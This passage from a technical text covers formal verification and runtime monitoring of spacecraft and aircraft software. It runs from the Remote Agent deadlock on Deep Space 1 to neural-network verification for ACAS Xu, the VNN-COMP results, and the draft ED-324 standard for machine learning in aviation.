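|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the lock table and finds no problem | | 7 |
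| 2 | Sees that the counter is still 7 and decides to sleep | | 7 |
| 3 | Paused by the scheduler | A locked property breaks and the system sends a wake-up signal | 8 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep | | 8 |

The signal arrived while the daemon was still awake, so it had no effect. The daemon then slept while a task kept relying on a condition that was no longer true. The team suggested a critical section, which would prevent the scheduler from switching tasks between the check and the sleep.

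The Remote Agent's developers told the team that it had probably found errors they would not have found otherwise, including a major design flaw.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had met 70% of the experiment's objectives, but at 7 a.m. engineers noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had checked its event counter, found no new events and gone to sleep, but the signal had arrived between the check and the sleep. A daemon in the same software had contained the same mistake two years earlier.

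More than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed had never triggered the deadlock. It depended on exactly when the scheduler switched tasks, which testers did not control. The spacecraft was healthy, and a single command could turn the experiment off. Engineers found the cause by late that afternoon, and on Friday they ran a new six-hour scenario that met the remaining objectives. They also wrote a correction, but the mission decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

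The Ames team then spent a weekend trying to find the fault without help from the developers. One group read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, which did not know where the first suspected the fault, modelled those lines in Java. A new tool called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which reported the deadlock.

The team knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, so this was not a blind test of model checking. The model checker confirmed a suspicion that came from reading the code.

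Programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended, so Pecheur, a member of the team, was too generous in a later talk when he asked whether verification could have found the fault and answered, "V&V found it... two years ago!" The study was also a trial of the method, and the team had neither the staff nor the mandate to check the whole Executive. But the team had already described the mistake precisely, and searching the new code for the same sequence, a check followed by a wait, might have been enough to find the fault.

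### From hand-made models to automatic ones

Havelund and colleagues concluded that modelling by hand took too long, and they developed two tools to reduce the work. The first, Java PathFinder, could not read the Remote Agent's LISP, so the weekend team still had to rewrite the suspicious lines by hand.

The second tool simplified Java programs automatically. The event counter can grow without limit, which gives a model checker infinitely many states to explore. In its weekend model, the team had made the counter restart after every third event, without proving that this preserved errors. The tool instead replaces the counts with a true-or-false variable that records whether a task's saved count equals the current one. When an event increases the current count, equal counts become unequal. Unequal counts may or may not become equal, so the model checker explores both outcomes unless other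 information rules one out. The simplified program is therefore a conservative representation in DO-333's sense.

### Later work at JPL, in Europe and in China

Cost was a strong reason to continue with formal verification. *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification* describes the usual verification of spacecraft software as an expensive process in which engineers have to devise, run and review many scenarios.

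Gerard Holzmann, who created SPIN, later founded a laboratory for reliable software at JPL. His 2014 article *Mars Code* describes the software of the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012. The software had about three million lines of code, far too many for a model checker. JPL ran several commercial and research static analysers on all of it, and developers had to respond to the warnings during code review. Most such analysers search for likely bugs and are not sound, so a report with no warnings does not prove the code correct.

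Engineers used SPIN only for a few concurrent components, such as the rover's flash file system and the algorithm that decides which of its two computers takes control at start-up. This choice followed from experience with the Remote Agent, where concurrency caused the errors that testing was least likely to find.

In Europe, the Astrée analyzer has applied abstract interpretation to a complete program. Its developers report that in 2008 it proved the absence of run-time errors in a C version of the docking software for ESA's Automated Transfer Vehicle, which carried cargo to the International Space Station. The proof did not show that the vehicle would dock correctly. Published Chinese work includes the Sun-search study, whose check of recorded traces was closer to testing than to proof.

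### Turning a formula into a monitor

Engineers can also use a temporal formula to help protect a spacecraft after launch. In runtime monitoring, a tool turns the formula into a small program that runs alongside the flight software and reports any violation. The monitor checks only the current execution rather than every possible one, so the size of the software hardly matters.

Suppose that a spacecraft may fire its engine only if the ground has armed it and has not cancelled the arming since. With the past-time operator `S` (since), the rule is:

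`H(burn → (¬cancel S arm))`

The formula `p S q` is true if `q` was true at some step, now or earlier, and `p` has been true at every step after that. As with `O` (once), the monitor needs only one remembered value, because there are just two ways for the formula to be true now:

- `q` is true now.
- `p` is true now, and `p S q` was already true one step ago.

With `ok` as the remembered value, the update rule is:

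`ok = arm ∨ (¬cancel ∧ previous ok)`

Before the first step, `ok` is false. In C, the monitor takes a few lines:

```c
static bool ok = false;

void monitor(bool arm, bool cancel, bool burn) {
    ok = arm || (!cancel && ok);
    if (burn && !ok) report_violation();
}
```

Here is the monitor at work:

| Step | `arm` | `cancel` | `burn` | `ok` | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | true | none |
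| 2 | false | false | true | true | none |
| 3 | false | true | false | false | none |
| 4 | false | false | true | false | violation |

The monitor re-evaluates the part of the formula inside `H` at each step, so one violation does not leave the alarm on for the rest of the mission. The update rule also makes explicit a choice that is hidden in the English sentence. If the commands to arm and to cancel arrive in the same step, `ok` becomes true and the engine may fire. A cautious engineer would probably want the cancellation to take priority, and would change the rule to `¬cancel ∧ (arm ∨ previous ok)`.

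Time limits also need a counter. To check that a signal has been present for the last 100 steps, the monitor adds one to the counter at each step where the signal is present and resets it to zero when the signal is absent.

### Copilot and Ogma

Ogma and Copilot can generate the monitor from a FRETish requirement, so engineers do not have to write these update rules by hand. Mavridou's *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* describes the result as "hard real-time" code, which means each update must finish within a fixed time. On a spacecraft, a monitor that sometimes exceeded this limit could delay the software it was supposed to protect.

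FRET can import existing requirements. Mavridou's example is the public requirements list for NASA's core Flight Executive, part of a framework that many missions reuse. An engineer still has to rewrite each imported requirement in FRETish before a tool can monitor it.

The monitor is also flight software, so it needs its own evidence. For each monitor, a companion tool for Copilot proves that the generated C code computes what its specification prescribes.

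Some teams may prefer to use monitors during testing and remove them before launch. ECSS requires suppliers to run unit, integration and validation tests on code without added measuring instructions, so these teams would have to repeat the tests after removing the monitors.

### Monitors compared with proofs

A runtime monitor checks only the current execution, so it reports a fault only when the fault happens, whereas an attempted proof can reveal it before launch. But the monitor observes the real processor, sensors and compiled code, whose behavior must be assumed in a proof. The monitor can therefore catch a failed sensor or a compiler bug that no proof about the source code would reveal.

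A runtime monitor cannot check some requirements. The Remote Agent's abort requirement, for example, sets no deadline, so a monitor could never report a violation. If the requirement had set a limit of, say, ten steps, a counter could have detected that the daemon had missed an event. The monitor would have to run separately from the processes it watches, or a deadlock could stop it too.

A monitor's report is also useful only if something can respond in time. On Mars Polar Lander, a monitor for the lost requirement would have reported the violation just as the engines shut down. To save the lander, it would have had to block the shutdown command before it reached the engines. A monitor with that ability could also cause an accident, since a false alarm could keep the engines running after touchdown.

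Proof and runtime monitoring work well together when the monitor checks the proof's assumptions. An engineer might prove that a calculation cannot overflow as long as the velocity stays below a limit, and then monitor the velocity in flight. If the velocity exceeds the limit, the spacecraft can switch to a simpler mode before it relies on a result that the proof no longer covers. Engineers still have to design that simpler mode, and unlike the identical backup unit on Ariane 501, it must not depend on the same assumption.

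## Aircraft software that contains neural networks

A neural network is a calculation with thousands or millions of numerical constants, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a large collection of examples. Manufacturers want to use networks for tasks that conventional software does badly, such as finding a runway in a camera image, and to replace calculations that take too much memory or time. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that such systems pose a new challenge because their abilities are learned instead of designed.

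### No requirement behind a weight

In a common kind of network, each node adds up its inputs, multiplied by their weights, and replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers call this replacement ReLU. Here is a complete network with two such nodes:

`y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)`

This network outputs the absolute value of `x`, and a reader can see what each part contributes. Nobody can say what any single weight is for in a network with 60,000 of them.

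DO-178C relies on engineers deriving a design from requirements, tracing code back to those requirements and measuring the structural coverage of tests. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this is difficult for neural networks. A network's intended behaviour comes from training data, so there are few "shall" statements from which to derive a design. Engineers cannot interpret a weight, so they cannot trace it to a requirement. Structural coverage also loses its value, because every input exercises all the nodes to some degree and a single test can reach 100%.

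*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a GE Aerospace study for the FAA, describes a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. One high-level requirement is that the network compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's. A low-level requirement would normally specify how to compute that angle. The one in this study instead requires the training data to include every known variation in the input that can affect the output.

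A neural network's accuracy depends heavily on its training data. A network trained only on morning images had a mean squared error of 2.3 on new morning images and 103 on night images. A network of the same design, trained on images from all conditions, had errors of 3.2 and 15.7. A reviewer comparing the two programs would see only that their numerical weights differ.

The high-level requirement is also hard to formalise. The network receives each image as 128 grey values. A formal version of the requirement would have to define the correct angle for every combination of those values that shows a runway, and such a definition would leave little need for a network.

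### What engineers can specify

Engineers can still state narrower properties. The table's two examples are a network that advises a pilot to turn and one that predicts how long a bearing will last.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Local robustness | Changing each input by at most δ from a chosen point does not change the advised turn |
| Output bounds | If the sensor readings are within given ranges, the predicted life is between 100 and 200 hours |
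| Monotonicity | More vibration never leads to a longer predicted life |

None of these shows that an answer is correct. For example, a network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust and satisfies the monotonicity property. Local robustness also covers only inputs near the chosen point, so engineers have to decide which points to check, much as testers choose test cases.

### The ACAS Xu networks

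ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified avionics hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

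Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

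`(1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 ∧ heading ≥ 3.10 ∧ own_speed ≥ 980 ∧ intruder_speed ≥ 960) → clear > min(weak_left, weak_right, strong_left, strong_right)`

The formula requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. It needs no temporal operators because each network uses only its current inputs.

The property rules out a gross error but does not prove that the advice is safe. At these speeds, the aircraft approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart. The property also accepts any turn, including one towards the intruder. Katz and colleagues left for future work a proof that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

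### What Reluplex proved

The two-node network shows why such proofs are hard. Suppose the property is that `y` is at most 1 whenever `x` is between −1 and 1. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so interval analysis shows only that `y` is at most 2. The tool can prove the property by considering positive and negative `x` separately, because one node is then always zero and the other equals the absolute value of `x`.

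Every ReLU node can double the number of cases to check, so 300 nodes give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within each case the network is linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can check it. Reluplex extends that method by letting nodes temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It tries to repair each violation, and splits the problem into two cases only after several repairs of the same node. Often, splitting on about 10% of the nodes was enough.

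These are some of the results:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the "clear" score stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
| 2: under similar conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3: no "clear" advice for the head-on intruder | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 7.8 hours |
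| 7: no strong turn if vertical separation is large | No answer for the 1 network checked | Timed out |
| 8: after "weak left" with large vertical separation, the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | Violated by the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

The two kinds of violation had different causes. For property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the specification was too strict.

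Reluplex's proofs would not have met DO-333's requirement that the analysis be sound. The tool used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that periodically correcting the accumulated rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, which come from the same ten properties, within 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other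 47. The three tools used graphics processors, so some of the improvement since 2017 comes from hardware.

The best tools bound each node with straight lines instead of fixed intervals. In the two-node network, `max(0, x)` is at most `(x + 1)/2` for `x` between −1 and 1, and `max(0, −x)` is at most `(1 − x)/2`. The two bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem and tries again.

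The competition also included 50 new monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu. Four tools found a counterexample to every one. The organisers had not yet received a description of these properties, so it is unclear whether any of the violations matter for safety.

Networks that process images are harder to verify. On 200 problems with small photographs, selected to exclude easy cases, the best tool solved 80%. Another set used networks trained to make robustness proofs easier. With pixel changes of up to 3% of the brightness range, these networks classified about 57% of one collection's images correctly, and a leading tool could prove robustness for only about 35%, both far below what an aircraft would need.

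Attaching a second network that generates the images makes it possible to write a specification without referring to pixels. In a problem set about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings, so the property can relate the steering command directly to the aircraft's position. Nine tools solved all 60 of these problems. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so someone would have to show that these include everything the real camera might see.

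The tools are not yet reliable enough to trust without checking. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, made one such error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although AI wrote its code from its developers' prompts. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds, similar to the certificates that Kind 2 produces.

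Two programs can run the same network and produce slightly different outputs because they round numbers differently, so a property that barely holds in one may fail in the other. As with compiled code, a developer would have to show that the proof still holds on the aircraft's computer.

### The ForMuLA project

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal analysis on an industrial neural network in the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, so that ground maintenance staff can replace them at the right time. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* lists stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour as properties that formal methods can assess for a set of objectives in the agency's machine learning guidance. Cofer (2023) describes the result as a proposal to accept formal methods as a means of compliance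 with those objectives.

The bearing estimator suits formal analysis because engineers can say which readings should shorten the predicted life and what range the prediction should fall in. They can write few such rules for camera images. The project also found that the tools need to scale better before they can handle networks with many more inputs.

Collins gave the competition three networks for a similar task, each with 400 to 800 inputs. The 62 problems cover robustness, monotonicity and output bounds. In 2026, seven tools solved all of them and found 17 violations. Tool speed is no longer the main obstacle to verifying networks of this size.

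It is harder to determine how well a network performs on unseen inputs. EASA expects applicants to quantify this, and they usually do so statistically, with a stated level of confidence. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a Collins method that seeks a mathematically guaranteed bound instead.

### The draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States) for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. It would cover the training data, the training and the checks on the trained network, while DO-178C would still govern the software that runs the network.

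The standard is late. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). At the time, it was working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

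The first edition will cover only networks that engineers train on labelled examples before installation and that do not change in service. It will also cover nothing above level C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. It would therefore exclude GE's runway system.

The draft includes the use of formal methods, a topic of EUROCAE's video *AI in Aviation* (2025), in which Darren Cofer of Collins took part. Until the final text appears, applicants cannot know how much credit they will get for a proof about a network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. That concern could favour robustness proofs, because they examine the trained network itself and because sensitivity to small input changes is one of the characteristics the FAA wants applicants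 to address.

For now, authorities decide case by case. The FAA and Collins have agreed on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and pilots can ignore the suggestions.

### A monitor around the network

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA-sponsored report published in June 2026, covers research from 2021 to 2024. It concludes that assurance methods and certification processes must advance significantly before safety-critical aircraft systems can rely on machine learning. It also assesses risk-reduction methods, including run-time assurance, in which a monitor can switch control to a simpler backup.

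This design is attractive because developers can verify the monitor and the backup by conventional methods. It works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. A few lines of code can confirm that a suggested altitude is within the aircraft's limits, but a monitor cannot check whether a runway angle is right without another source of information about the runway.

GE's runway system has three cameras, each with its own network. A filter in front of each network rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The flight management system, which combines the three results, must announce a failure if they all disagree for 10 cycles in a row. Unlike "recognise a runway", this rule is easy to formalise with a counter:

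`G(disagree_cycles ≥ 10 → announce)`

Paul and colleagues acknowledge that a network may give a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has not seen before. The filter would let that image through, so the comparison has to catch the error. However, if the three networks have the same weights, an unusual runway marking could cause all three to give the same wrong answer.

Detecting the error may not be enough. The study's safety assessment rates both incorrect steering and loss of steering as catastrophic, so a monitor that rejects a bad answer still leaves a catastrophic failure unless a pilot or another system can steer.

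ACAS Xu can use its original table as a backup for its neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that divides the possible inputs into boxes. For each box, a formal verification tool checks whether all the advice the network could give agrees with the table. The hybrid keeps extracts from the table for inputs where the network cannot be relied on. In an earlier study, the two best versions agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time and needed extracts of 162 and 39 kilobytes. Their networks were 122 and 218 megabytes, far larger than the 3 megabytes of the 2017 networks but much smaller than the full table. This approach needs a trusted answer for every input, which nobody has for camera images of runways.
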